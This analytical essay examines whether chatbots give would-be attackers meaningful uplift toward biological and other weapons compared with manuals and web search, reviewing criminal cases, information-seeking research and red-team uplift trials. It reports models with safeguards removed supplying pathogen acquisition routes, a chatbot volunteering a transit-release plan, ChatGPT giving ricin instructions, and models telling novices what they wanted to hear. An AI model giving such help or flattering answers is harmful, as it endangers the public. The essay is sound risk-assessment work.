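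Beginners had trouble telling good manuals from bad ones, which Stenersen attributes to an "information overflow". One forum member suspected that somebody had altered the formulas in a series of lessons to injure anyone who followed them. Stenersen does not say whether the suspicion was justified, and a reader without training would have had no safe way to check.

The better material had gaps too. Stenersen found 27 instructional videos made at least partly by militants or their supporters, none of them about biological weapons. Twenty were clearly better than the rest, and 19 of those came from Hizballah, the Lebanese armed movement. But a viewer of one Hizballah video complained that it explained nothing and was only for people who already had advanced skills.

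### What the manuals contributed to crimes

The Justice Department also looked for evidence that criminals had used such instructions. Between 1985 and June 1996, investigators of at least 30 bombings and four attempted bombings recovered literature that the suspects had taken from the internet. FBI counts in a National Academies publication total 9,751 completed bombings for 1990 to 1995 alone, and 30 is about 0.3% of that. But the figure of 30 excludes printed manuals, few people had internet access for most of the period, and police never searched the homes of bombers they did not identify.

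The number of bombing incidents in the United States rose almost fourfold between 1984 and 1994. The Justice Department said it had no data on how much of the increase, if any, came from the wider availability of bomb-making instructions. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online*, the department still expected the instructions to play a significant role in future attacks, and its report later helped create a federal offence of distributing such material for use in violent crime.

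In many of its examples, the department inferred that people had used a manual because they had a copy. Investigators of the 1993 World Trade Center bombing, for instance, found manuals copied from American books among the belongings of people connected with the attack. This is weak evidence, because someone planning a bombing would probably collect such manuals whether or not they were helpful.

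A bombing suspect in Topeka, Kansas, told investigators that he had built his devices from a description in *Reader's Digest* of bombs used in an earlier murder. In another case, which reached a federal appeals court in 1985, a murderer had built his bomb with the help of a Marine Corps training manual. Printed information can therefore be enough for someone to build a simple working weapon. The substitution premise also looks strong for such devices, since a chatbot can hardly make the information much more available than a popular magazine did.

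The department's report includes two cases involving ricin, a potent toxin. In 1991 four members of the Patriots Council, a tax-protest group in Minnesota, began trying to produce it after learning the process from a mail-order pamphlet. The FBI arrested them while they were still considering whom to attack, so the case doesn't show whether they could have carried out their plan. In 1993 Thomas Lavy tried to enter Canada with 130 grams of ricin, four guns and $89,000 in cash. A later search of his cabin turned up mail-order books on how to make the toxin. He killed himself before his trial, and the books alone don't prove that he made the ricin.

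Both cases suggest that written instructions can help people get part of the way to making a toxin. They are much weaker evidence about pandemics, because ricin does not multiply or spread from person to person. It comes from castor beans, so producing it does not involve growing a dangerous organism and keeping it alive.

The contribution of written material to explosives cases varied widely. In November 1995, Ray and Cecilia Lampley of Oklahoma and an associate began building a bomb from a manual. When Ray Lampley learned that he needed another component, he turned to a second book for it. The FBI arrested all three and found more manuals in the Lampleys' home. The books supplied most of the technical knowledge, but the group had to piece it together from several of them, which a chatbot might have done for them.

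The bombers who killed 191 people on commuter trains in Madrid in 2004 had also downloaded a series of online lessons. Stenersen doubts that the lessons had much influence, because they were one of many items the group had collected and other things clearly went into its training. The bombers got access to explosives from a former miner, whom they reached through a drug dealer, and better lessons would not have replaced these contacts.

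Nuclear weapons are the clearest case in which information was not enough. The US Department of Justice knew of about 117 threats since 1970 to set off a nuclear device, and about half came with sketches or phrases from public sources, including thrillers. As far as the department knew, nobody had ever built a working nuclear explosive from published information. Refined uranium, 1a3orn's example, explains this well because it is a single scarce material that governments can guard. It is less clear that biology has an equivalent.

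### Why militants still wanted teachers

In *Beyond the Internet*, the terrorism researcher Michael Kenney (2010) offers a general explanation of why manuals achieved so little. He distinguishes *techne*, technical knowledge that someone can write down as a series of steps, from *mētis*, practical knowledge that comes from experience. He argues that the internet spreads a great deal of techne but is not much use for spreading mētis. He thinks this is one likely reason why al-Qaeda and similar groups had used it so little for training.

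Kenney based his account on five months of fieldwork in Britain and Spain, where he interviewed militants and dozens of police and intelligence officials. In the National Institute of Justice's *Organizational Learning and Islamic Militancy* (2010), he contrasts two British plots. The medical doctors behind the failed car bombings in London and Glasgow in 2007 were better educated than the petty criminals who carried out the London transport bombings of 2005, in which 56 people died, but they were worse at making bombs. Two of the 2005 bombers had trained in Pakistan. Kenney adds that practice is necessary but risky, because police and neighbours may notice it. Some trainers therefore let students fire a weapon or set off a bomb only on the last day.

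Kenney's mētis includes local knowledge as well as manual skill. Two of the September 11 hijackers had trained in Afghanistan and fought in Bosnia, but in California they struggled to rent a flat and learn English, and they needed help from residents who knew the area. Yet a resident can put much of this knowledge into words, and so can a chatbot. Kenney was writing about documents and videos, which, unlike a chatbot, can't respond when a reader gets stuck.

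People could ask others online, but the answers were often poor. In August 1996, a member of an internet discussion group complained that a recipe for an explosive posted there had nearly blown his arms off. The Justice Department quotes the reply, which mocked him for wanting sympathy and told him not to cook at home next time.

Stenersen found somewhat more effort on the jihadist forums a decade later, but not much more competence. To test some researchers' claim that the internet had become a "virtual training camp", she looked for organised teaching as well as stored documents. Only al-Qaeda's branch in Saudi Arabia had systematically tried to train followers online, through a 2004 magazine that invited readers to send in questions. Elsewhere, most of the self-appointed experts seemed to have little or no practical experience. About 4% of the 19,000 discussions in one large forum were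 in the training section, where many participants seemed to be curious teenagers. Committed militants probably stayed away because they knew intelligence services were watching.

She concluded that the internet was closer to a "pre-school of jihad" than to a university. A prominent jihadist strategist whose work she discusses recommended online manuals for basic military skills but warned against making explosives without supervision by an experienced chemist.

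In *How did Europe's Global Jihadis Obtain Training for their Militant Causes?*, Nesser (2008) found that militants in Europe kept looking for real-life training even after they had lost the Afghan camps. With one possible exception, he knew of no cell that had developed its abilities only online. *'Bomb-making for Beginners'*, Stenersen's later study of an al-Qaeda online course, reports that such courses had few active participants but attracted wide interest.

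### Two explanations for the same failures

A sceptic can explain this history by saying that a lack of instructions was never the obstacle, because building a weapon takes practice, materials, secrecy and nerve, which a better text doesn't supply. If so, chatbots will change little. The rival explanation is that the manuals were unreliable and incomplete, and a confused reader could not ask them questions. In that case, the failures tell us very little about what people could do with a source that is usually right and answers questions.

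The militants' preference for training camps fits both explanations. A camp offers a teacher who corrects mistakes, as well as materials, practice and company. A chatbot could replace much of this if the teacher's answers were the most valuable part, but very little if the practice mattered most. The evidence from Kenney, Stenersen and Nesser shows that people wanted the combination, but not which part mattered most.

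The explosives cases help a little, because some of those instructions were good. Armies and engineers had written and tested some of them, and people such as the reader of the Marine Corps manual built working bombs. So the skill explanation is too strong if it means that instructions never matter. It is more plausible as a claim about difficult projects. In Madrid, the supply of explosives plainly mattered more than any text.

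In the biological cases, the instructions were bad and the work was difficult, so when someone failed it is usually impossible to tell which was responsible. A case in which people had accurate instructions but no teacher would separate the two explanations. The failure of Aum Shinrikyo's scientist, who had the relevant protocols, comes close, but laboratory trials that give novices a language model and no human teacher allow a better comparison.

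The biological cases are also too few to support a firm conclusion. Suppose 20 groups had tried to work from biological manuals and all had failed. If each had a 5% chance of success, all 20 would still fail about 36% of the time. Even with a 14% chance each, all 20 would fail about 5% of the time. Twenty failures would therefore be compatible with a risk that most governments would find alarming, and the real record contains fewer than 20 comparable attempts because the groups in it differ so much.

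The way cases come to light also distorts the picture. Researchers mostly learn about plots that police discovered, and careless plotters are easier to catch, so militants may look less capable than they are. The record also omits people who read a bad manual, saw that it was hopeless and gave up. Nobody can count them, but if there were many, poor instructions stopped more attempts than the known cases suggest, which would favour the bad-manual explanation. Stenersen studied only public websites. If militants received better teaching in private messages, the internet was more useful to them than she could see.

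The bad-manual explanation also has a selection problem. It relies on cases where investigators caught people with manuals, but most people who own or download one probably never try to build anything. The last incident the US Department of Justice mentions in its figures involved two children, aged 11 and 14, who burned themselves while following instructions from the internet. If most readers are merely curious, the small number of attacks is weak evidence about the quality of the manuals.

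A shortage of willing attackers could also explain much of the record on its own. American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates a year in the biological and biomedical sciences, according to Transformer, yet biological attacks remain extremely rare. These graduates have far more training than a manual provides, but almost none of them want to hurt anyone. This is less reassuring about chatbots, because the worry there concerns people who already want to do harm but lack the training.

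### What people have asked ChatGPT

The bad-manual explanation depends on chatbots being better than the manuals were. Some evidence on this comes from a July 2026 Wall Street Journal investigation into real conversations with ChatGPT. *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026) summarises the investigation's finding that hundreds of users around the world had asked the chatbot how to make poisons and biological weapons. OpenAI told the newspaper that most of the requests concerned poisons. The Journal's sources included current and former AI company employees, policy advisers and researchers who study biological weapons.

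Experts in biology and counter-terrorism later reviewed conversations and judged some of the answers lethally accurate, according to *WSJ*, Antena 3's Romanian account of the investigation. OpenAI employees described some of the instructions as simple enough for a high-school student interested in biology. One user received detailed instructions for making ricin and afterwards wrote of wanting to kill their parents. OpenAI suspended the accounts but did not inform the authorities, and US law did not require it to.

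According to Herald Business, an OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company's safety measures had become "significantly stronger" and that it trains its models to refuse requests for harmful instructions. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* reports that OpenAI rated GPT-5 as high-risk in the summer of 2025 because it could help people with limited education create biological hazards. Employees kept finding problematic answers after the release, but the company lowered the rating that autumn. Executives had also reportedly told staff that the models should not refuse too often, to avoid obstructing health researchers.

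If the reviewers were right, at least some of ChatGPT's answers were free of the errors that Stenersen found in the biological manuals. This is some evidence against the assumption that a chatbot will repeat whatever nonsense is online. It doesn't settle the substitution premise, because an expert can confirm that an answer is accurate without knowing whether its reader could have found an equally good one elsewhere. The Decoder leaves open whether chatbots create new risks or simply make existing information easier to find. According to the subheading of Pearl's article, reliable books are probably still more dangerous than AI models. That may be true for a reader who knows which books are reliable, but buyers of mail-order pamphlets and members of jihadist forums generally didn't know.

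Users of a chatbot can have the same difficulty. The reviewers described only some answers as accurate, and they needed their expertise to tell which. A novice who gets one good answer and one bad one may trust both. According to Transformer, when Google and Anthropic had experts test Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, the models generally sped up experts' research but confused novices by giving answers they wanted to hear and leaving out detail. Both companies have since released stronger models. But a user can ask a chatbot to explain a step again or suggest what might have gone wrong, and even a middling reply would be more help than the man with the nearly fatal recipe got in 1996.

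The Decoder mentions a recent study which found that terrorist groups already use every major chatbot. Like the manuals that police found in bombers' homes, this shows interest and access. To know whether the chatbots helped, investigators would need to find out what each group could do beforehand, what it asked, and whether the answers changed what it managed to do. Chat logs might make this easier than it was with books, because they record a plotter's questions in order, while a manual does not show which pages its owner read.

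## Knowing what to ask

People using a search engine have to think of a question and put it into words that lead to the right pages. Both are easier for someone who already knows the field. Defenders of the substitution premise tend to overlook this because they compare a chatbot's answer with pages that exist somewhere online, rather than with the pages a particular person would have thought to look for. Librarians and information scientists studied this problem decades before chatbots existed, and their work helps explain how a model could be useful even if every fact in its answers is public.

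### From a vague worry to a search term

*Question-Negotiation and Information Seeking in Libraries* (Taylor, 1968) describes four levels a question passes through before it reaches a library's files. The table applies them to someone with a sick houseplant.

| Taylor's name for the level | What the person has | Houseplant example |
|---|---|---|
| Visceral need | A vague dissatisfaction, perhaps impossible to express | The plant doesn't look right |
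| Conscious need | A rambling description of the problem | "The leaves are yellow and floppy, and I don't know if it's the light or my watering or something else" |
| Formalised need | A clear statement of the question | "Why would a plant droop and turn yellow when its soil is wet?" |
| Compromised need | The question recast to suit the system | "drooping plant how much water" |

The compromised version omits the two most useful facts, that the leaves are yellow and the soil is wet. A plant in waterlogged soil can droop as if it were thirsty, because roots without air stop taking up water. Someone who types the last version into a search engine may well find advice to water the plant more.

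Taylor interviewed librarians and information specialists, many of whom worked with engineers and scientists. They worked back from the compromised question towards what the person needed by asking about the subject, the purpose, the person's background and the kind of answer that would be acceptable. One engineer, for example, asked for material on "contact terminals". The librarian had practical experience of radio engineering but still needed several exchanges to establish which type the engineer meant. Taylor thought this happened because an enquirer has to describe "not something he knows, but rather something he does not know".

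The four levels came from earlier theoretical work, not the interviews, and Taylor acknowledged that nobody had quantitative data on the process. But he cited studies of how people choose information sources, in which ease of access mattered more than the amount or quality of the information. If that is still true, the substitution premise's requirement that public sources could replace a model "with little inconvenience" is hard to meet.

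In 1980 the information scientist Nicholas Belkin proposed that people look for information because of an "anomalous state of knowledge". They notice that something is missing from what they know, or doesn't fit, but they generally can't specify what would fix it. In *ASK for Information Retrieval* (1982), Belkin, Oddy and Brooks used this idea to criticise the search systems of the time, which returned whichever document most closely matched the query. Such a system treats the query as a rough description of the ideal document, even though the person writing it lacks the knowledge that document would contain. Belkin and colleagues studied the needs of 35 people and thought this kind of matching would suit only two, a rough figure based on an intuitive judgement about their own classification.

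They proposed instead to let people describe their problem freely and work toward an answer through repeated exchanges, which is close to how people now use chatbots.

Even someone who knows what they want may not know what other people call it. In *The vocabulary problem in human-system communication* (1987), Furnas, Landauer and colleagues studied the words that people spontaneously chose for objects in five areas of computer use. In every area, two people had a less than 20% chance of favouring the same term. In simulations, a system that recognised only its designer's favourite word failed 80 to 90% of the time in many common situations. Accepting many alternative names improved the results several-fold.

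These figures do not apply directly to the web, where a page may contain hundreds of words and search engines recognise many synonyms. The problem remains when the useful page relies on a technical term the searcher does not know. If a plant's leaves turn yellow between green veins, its owner can describe what they see, but a botanist can search for "interveinal chlorosis" and find the specialist literature immediately.

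White, Dumais and Teevan (2009), in *Characterizing the Influence of Domain Expertise on Web Search Behavior*, examined search logs in medicine, finance, law and computer science. They reported that experts search differently from non-experts, and that earlier research had suggested experts also find what they want more often. Vocabulary may be one reason for experts' greater success, but they are also better at recognising a good page.

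### What a chatbot does with a vague request

Suppose the owner of the houseplant writes to a chatbot, "My plant looks awful and I want to save it. I water it every day." This would be a poor search query, but a chatbot can work with it because the owner doesn't have to reduce the problem to keywords. The message therefore includes the daily watering, which the owner probably mentioned as proof of good care, not as a symptom.

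The chatbot can then supply the terms "overwatering" and "root rot", which are useful search terms even for an owner who distrusts chatbots. Next, it can break the goal of saving the plant into smaller questions the owner can answer, such as whether the soil is wet below the surface, whether the roots are firm or soft, how much light the plant gets and whether there are insects under the leaves.

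A language model can also raise matters a plant's owner never mentioned. Its reply might include a question about whether the pot has a drainage hole, or a warning that the plant is poisonous to cats. An owner who doesn't know that houseplants can poison cats would have no reason to look this up.

A good gardening page can do much of the same. Somebody who writes an article called "Why is my plant dying?" has anticipated what readers won't know and will probably mention the drainage hole. Many such pages cover common problems, so the substitution premise is strong for those. It is weaker for unusual problems, because there may be no such page, or people may need the technical term to find it.

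Chatbots can also fail here. If the owner asks only how much more water a drooping plant needs, a chatbot may simply suggest an amount, whereas one of Taylor's librarians would have asked what the plant looked like. Search engines now differ less from chatbots, but only because they have added answers written by a language model.

### Two exercises from 2023

Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), conceived two early exercises to test whether chatbots give this kind of help with dangerous biology. *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) describes the earlier one, which took place in an MIT class. Three groups of three or four people, none with a technical background in the life sciences, spent an hour asking GPT-4, Bing and other chatbots how someone might cause a pandemic.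 They could also use search engines.

The chatbots named pathogens that experts also worry about, directed the groups to published protocols and made suggestions for people without laboratory skills. Their answers also led to new questions. When the chatbots introduced a laboratory technique while answering a broader question about how scientists obtain viruses, the students were prompted to ask for protocols. But when the chatbots explained why one pathogen would be very hard to make, they missed a further obstacle, which a person without training would have had no reason to ask about.

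Soice and colleagues called this a qualitative classroom exercise, not a rigorous experiment. They kept no detailed records and based their account on what the groups reported at the end. No group worked with search engines alone, so nobody can tell how much the students would have found without the chatbots. The students had also heard experts discuss deliberate pandemics before the exercise, which gave them a head start over other novices. The researchers nevertheless concluded that language models would make pandemic-class agents widely accessible as soon as someone credibly identified them. An hour of questions without laboratory work can't support that conclusion.

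*Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access to pandemic agents?* (Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, 2023) reports the other exercise, which 1a3orn criticised. The 17 participants ranged from complete non-experts to graduate students in synthetic biology. They spent one to three hours with two versions of Llama 2, one with its safeguards intact and one trained further to remove them. The researchers told participants to make their pretended malice obvious and to find out how to obtain a historical pandemic virus, searching the web where necessary.

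The researchers had privately drawn up a checklist of the information each route to the virus would require. No participant gathered enough to complete any route, although one came very close. Whenever participants had missed an important item, the researchers asked the unrestricted model about it themselves, and each time it gave the information. By their own tests, the model could take a user through the easiest route in 30 minutes if the user recognised and ignored its mistakes. The participants had more than 30 minutes with the same model, but they didn't have the checklist.

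This finding complicates both sides of the argument. Getting an item out of the model by asking precisely the right question doesn't show that the model is better than a search engine, because an expert with the checklist could presumably have found the item online too. Gopal and colleagues wrote that online sources and scientific publications contain enough information to map out several feasible routes, depending partly on a person's technical skill. But if novices can miss information in a model, they can also miss it on the web, so showing that something is online doesn't show that they would have found it.

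The exercise had no group limited to search engines, so it could not show how much the model had added to public sources. One of the researchers later conceded this weakness. All but one of the participants found the unrestricted version of the model much more helpful than the restricted one, but neither version was compared with the internet.

The model's errors wasted a good deal of participants' time. One participant wrote that the papers the model named were often fake, but that it was still a good way to start looking for information. The model seems to have helped this person mainly by suggesting what to search for.

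### What surprised an expert

David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist who has advised the US government on biological threats, gave a more recent account of a model going beyond what it was asked. According to The New York Times, an AI company hired him to test a chatbot before its release. One evening in the summer of 2025, the chatbot explained how to make a pathogen resist treatment and described a plan to release it by exploiting a security lapse in a large public transit system. Relman said it was "answering questions that I hadn't thought to ask it". SFist's *Scientists say AI bots gave them advice on creating biological weapons* (2026) summarises him as saying that the chatbot added steps without prompting.

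Relman's test is evidence that a model's answers can include important points the user didn't ask about, but it can't show how often they do. A confidentiality agreement prevents him from naming the chatbot, and he asked the newspaper to leave out the specifics because he feared inspiring an attack. Other researchers therefore can't check the answers or see what a search engine would have found.

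A novice might not gain more than Relman did, even though a novice would think of fewer questions unaided. Relman's knowledge probably shaped his prompts, which led to these answers. A novice might have asked a vaguer question and received a vaguer answer, or missed the significance of an important detail.

Relman was also an expert in only part of what he was testing. A microbiologist may know little more than anyone else about transit security, so he was closer to a novice on that part of the plan. His surprise at that part is some evidence that models help people outside their own field. It is weaker evidence that the plan would have worked, because a transport security specialist could judge that better.

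Another scientist, who spoke to The New York Times anonymously, asked Google's Deep Research for a protocol for making a virus and received 8,000 words. He said the answer was not entirely accurate but could still have significantly helped someone with malicious intent. An answer that long will cover many things its reader didn't ask about, but a novice wouldn't know which parts to doubt.

### When the model does well and its users don't

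Medicine provides a much larger test of what ordinary people get out of a capable model. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, February 2026) reports a randomised study of 1,298 UK adults. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about health problems that could arise in daily life and agreed on the best course of action for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. Participants then had to choose a course of action and name the conditions they had considered.

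The researchers randomly assigned people to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that used whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group relied on internet searches or their own knowledge. Each of the four groups produced 600 responses. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models, without a human user.

| Share of cases with at least one relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
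|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, given the whole scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model, at some point in its conversation with a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| User's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of people with a model. If 33% of the people with a model succeeded, for example, about 46% of the control group did. The models alone chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time on average. People with a model did so less than 44.2% of the time, which was not significantly different from the control group.

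The table shows where the conversations failed. A model working alone received everything the doctors had written, but in conversation it received only what the user mentioned. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the user's first message contained only part of the necessary information, and in 7 of those the user mentioned further symptoms later. Some people asked narrow questions, such as whether the problem could be related to stress, which limited how useful the model's reply could be. Doctors interview their patients because patients may not know which symptoms are important.

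Even more was lost after the model mentioned a relevant condition. The models named an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Users listed an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, of which 38.7% were correct, so they did only slightly better than someone picking from the model's suggestions at random.

Some of the blame lies with the models. Two users described the symptoms of the same kind of brain haemorrhage in very similar words. One received the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room. But some users steered the conversation away from the model's mistakes, so people without medical training could sometimes get good help.

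Bean and colleagues also repeated the experiment with language models playing the patients. These simulated patients identified a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people, and their results for each scenario showed no relationship to the human results. A company that tests its chatbot on simulated novices could therefore badly misjudge how much it would help real ones.

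The same difficulty seems to arise in biology. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, models working alone often outscored novices who used them, and in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, novices had trouble with follow-up questions.

The health study gives sceptics of biological risk some support, but it is an imperfect guide to what an attacker could do. Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and several generations of models have come out since. They expect newer models to score higher on medical tests but are unsure whether users would benefit. Their participants received £2.25 each for thinking about an imaginary illness, whereas someone planning an attack could return to the same problem for weeks and learn to ask better questions.

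The scenarios also involved common conditions, which most people know something about and can easily look up, and Bean and colleagues note that the results might differ for rare ones. An unfamiliar laboratory project is more like a rare disease, so a model might have a bigger advantage over a search engine. But a novice would also find it harder to fully describe a failed experiment than a terrible headache, because they may not realise that a detail such as slight cloudiness in a tube is worth mentioning.

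Training models to ask for missing details, as doctors and reference librarians do, may reduce the first of these losses, even if the models learn nothing more about the subject. It is less clear that this would help people choose among the suggestions they receive. Gopal and colleagues' participants missed items that the model could supply if asked the right question. A newer model might include those items unprompted, as Relman's chatbot did, but a novice could still overlook them in a long answer. For example, the owner of the houseplant may receive eight suggestions, including checking that the pot drains, and try the fertiliser first.

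## Selecting, combining and correcting scattered sources

Someone who has asked good questions and found relevant pages still has to turn those pages into a plan. The pages may contradict one another, each may cover only part of the task, and some will contain mistakes. Many critics of the repackaging claim accept that the facts are public but argue that a language model helps at this stage by choosing reliable sources, combining information that no single document brings together, and catching errors. People do the same three things outside biology, for example when repairing an old brick wall.

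### Three ways to help and to mislead

Many web pages recommend cement mortar for brickwork, but conservation guides warn that it can damage old, soft brick by trapping damp. Both are right about some walls. A chatbot can ask how old the wall is, or infer it from a mention of a Victorian house, and recommend lime mortar if the wall is old. It can do this because its training text included many explanations of why the advice differs. If it can search the web, it can also compare who wrote each page and when.

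A model may simply follow the most common advice. Cement suits most modern walls, so someone who forgets to mention that their house is old may get the wrong answer. The model can also support its choice by citing a guide that doesn't exist, as Llama 2 often did with scientific papers in one of the 2023 exercises. A single confident answer can also hide disagreement between sources that a page of search results would show.

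Joining sources is closer to what Swanson did with fish oil. According to guides, lime mortar needs several weeks without frost, and weather records show that the town's first frost usually comes in mid-October. A model can combine these facts to work out that this owner should finish by early September, even though no page gives that deadline. But it can also combine facts that don't belong together. Lime mortars harden at different speeds, and a model may take the proportions from a page about one kind and the drying time from a page about another. Every figure in the answer then has a real source, but the mortar it describes doesn't exist. This kind of error can be harder to detect than an invented answer, because looking up each figure separately seems to confirm it.

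For the third job, suppose the owner's plan calls for three parts sand to one part lime, measured by weight. The recipe meant volume, and lime powder is much lighter than sand, so the mix would contain far too much lime. The owner has no reason to search for this mistake, but a model that reads the plan can point it out. Models can also catch errors in published work. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) gives the share of terrorist attacks that used a biological weapon, 36 out of 209,706, as 0.0001%, when it is about 0.017%.

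A model that corrects errors will sometimes make right things wrong. In the earlier example, a person's draft contains ten pieces of knowledge, each with an 80% chance of being right. If the model repairs 70% of the wrong ones and spoils 2% of the right ones, each piece ends up with a 92.4% chance of being right, and the chance that all ten are right rises from 11% to about 45%. If it spoils 10% of the right ones instead, the chance that all ten are right rises only to 22%. If it spoils 17.5%, the damage cancels out the repairs and the chance stays at 11%.

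The better the draft, the fewer such mistakes it takes for a model to do more harm than good. If each piece starts out right 95% of the time, that happens when the model spoils more than about 3.7% of the right ones. The same model could therefore help a beginner and hurt a specialist who accepted all its corrections.

Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) makes much of the critics' case. It describes the internet as "cluttered with contradictory and misleading information" and notes that a website can't help someone who runs into difficulty partway through a process. It argues that a sufficiently advanced model may serve as "a guide to reliable information", supply practical knowledge that is hard to find in writing, and analyse data immediately. Guiding people to reliable information requires only public material, so that part of the argument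 holds even if every fact in a model's answers is online. But a model can also guide people badly, and only a comparison with people who use the internet alone can show whether the help outweighs the mistakes.

### RAND's planning teams

Mouton and colleagues made such a comparison at RAND, with models from the summer of 2023. Teams of three researchers played attackers and wrote a plan for a biological attack in one of four invented scenarios. Each member could spend up to 80 hours on it over seven weeks. In every scenario, one team had only the internet, and two others also had a language model, either "LLM A" or "LLM B". Mouton and colleagues assigned the teams at random.

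Four experts in biology and four in security scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless), discussed their disagreements and then gave final scores. Mouton and colleagues measured a plan's viability by the geometric mean of its biological and operational scores, which is the square root of their product. One plan scored 1.25 for biology and 4.50 for operations, so its viability was √(1.25 × 4.50) ≈ 2.37, compared with an ordinary average of 2.88. The lower figure reflects an attack's need for both halves of the plan to work.

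| Scenario | Internet only | LLM A and internet | LLM B and internet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.21 | 2.87 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 4.32 | 5.11 | 3.24 |
| 3 | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 |
| 4 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.37 |
| Average | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 |

Each score in the first four rows belongs to a single team. On average, plans by teams with a model scored 0.22 points lower than plans by teams without one. If models made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that wide about 64% of the time. None of the plans was satisfactory. Mouton and colleagues concluded that planning such an attack was beyond what the models could help with, and that the models' troubling answers generally mirrored information readily available on the internet.

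Twelve teams are too few to rule out a substantial benefit. The 95% confidence interval calculated from the scores in the table, roughly the range of true effects that fit the data, runs from about 1.2 points worse with a model to 0.8 points better. A gain of 0.8 points would be about 0.9 standard deviations, which most researchers would call large. The study is therefore poor evidence that these models added nothing, though it is fairly good evidence that they did not transform the plans.

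Differences between the teams probably mattered more than access to a model. The researchers suggested that each team include a strategist, someone with relevant biology experience and someone who knew language models, so many teams could already do some of the selecting and correcting themselves. Three extra teams show how widely the plans varied in quality. Two of them had models but knew little about biology or language models, and they wrote the worst and third-worst of all 15 plans.

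The third extra team had no background in biology but was highly experienced with language models, and it scored highest, at 5.24. Mouton and colleagues attributed its result in biology to diligent reading of the academic literature rather than to the model. The experts did not formally discuss its plan, as they did the others, and that discussion lowered the other scores by more than half a point on average. With a similar reduction, the team would have come second. Sceptics can still fairly cite it, because its members seem to have selected and combined public sources without much help. But its members were able to do that within the study's time limits, and the two lowest-scoring teams apparently were not.

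Refusals are a simpler reason the study might have missed an effect. LLM A declined to answer many detailed questions, so its users went back to search engines, and the trial partly compared the internet with itself. LLM B answered more freely but in small portions, and its users spent time getting it to answer and checking its answers. One team thought LLM B might be "a net neutral" after verification. Another said it had got the information it needed, but received the lowest score of the twelve main teams. Mouton and colleagues suggest that LLM B may have supplied false information that its users did not check, but could not confirm this. Users who rely on invented or blended facts would also believe they had what they needed.

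The generous time limit could also have hidden how much time the models saved. A member of one LLM A team said that the model "just saves time" and seemed to have nothing that was not in the literature. If a model halves the reading but everyone has up to 80 hours, teams without one can still finish, and the scores won't reflect the time saved. Someone working alone in the evenings without a model may never have enough time to finish the reading.

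In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Walsh (2024) argued that this study and another recent experiment were too limited to be treated as conclusive and were more useful as guides to future research. RAND itself later published a very different assessment, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025), which argued from examples that models could already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons. Examples alone can't show how much of that guidance people would have found without a model.

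### Anthropic's trial without safeguards

In its own planning trials, described in 2025, Anthropic avoided the problem of refusals by using a version of Claude without its safeguards. Participants had up to two days to draft a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the others had this version of Claude as well. The groups had eight to ten participants, hired through the contractors SepalAI and Mercor, according to *Human uplift trials* (2025), the Future of Life Institute's comparison of testing at seven AI companies. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed list of key steps.

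People given the Claude 4 models, especially Claude Opus 4, received "much higher scores" than the control group, and their plans had substantially fewer critical failures. Anthropic describes the gap in these words rather than as a ratio. A ratio would be hard to compare with other trials anyway, because scores have a maximum. If a control group averages 25% of the maximum, even perfect plans can score only four times as high.

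In other tests, experts probed the models for dangerous answers. Anthropic concluded that both Claude 4 models still made "critical errors that would have prevented real-world success for many actors", according to The Stack, a technology news site. A plan can therefore score far higher than others and still fail because of one mistake.

Anthropic presents its trial as an update to RAND's, which it says had a similar design, and credits the change in results to better models. Claude Opus 4 was certainly much better than the models of 2023, but the conditions also differed. Claude had no safeguards, so its users didn't lose time to refusals. They also had two days rather than seven weeks, which would make any time they saved more valuable. Under these conditions, RAND's result might have been different even with the old models, so the two trials can't show how much of the change came from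 progress in AI. The groups were also very small, and Anthropic was testing its own product, although it had outsiders grade the plans.

Anthropic acknowledges that a written plan is an imperfect stand-in for a weapon. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* concludes that existing evaluations make it plausible that language models enable amateurs to develop biological weapons, but do not provide strong evidence of it, largely because they reveal only a limited amount. It adds that the evaluations arguably fail to measure important physical bottlenecks, though Epoch AI was uncertain how strong an objection this is. The objection concerns the blocker premise. Planning is a reasonable test of the substitution premise, since it consists mostly of finding, judging and combining information.

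### Fifty-seven novices and eight task sets

A larger trial covered a wider range of tasks. Zhang and colleagues, most of whom worked at Scale AI, SecureBio or universities, recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. These novices worked on problems from eight sets of biology tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. In the model condition, they could consult systems from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic side by side. They could also use Deep Research, a Google tool that searches the web and writes a detailed report, and did so in 37.5% of the tasks in that condition. In the control condition, they had web search and other ordinary sources.

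Accuracy rose from about 5% in the control condition to over 17% with models. In their abstract, Zhang and colleagues describe this as "4.16× more accurate", but 4.16 is an odds ratio (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Accuracy with models was about 3.4 times that of the control condition.

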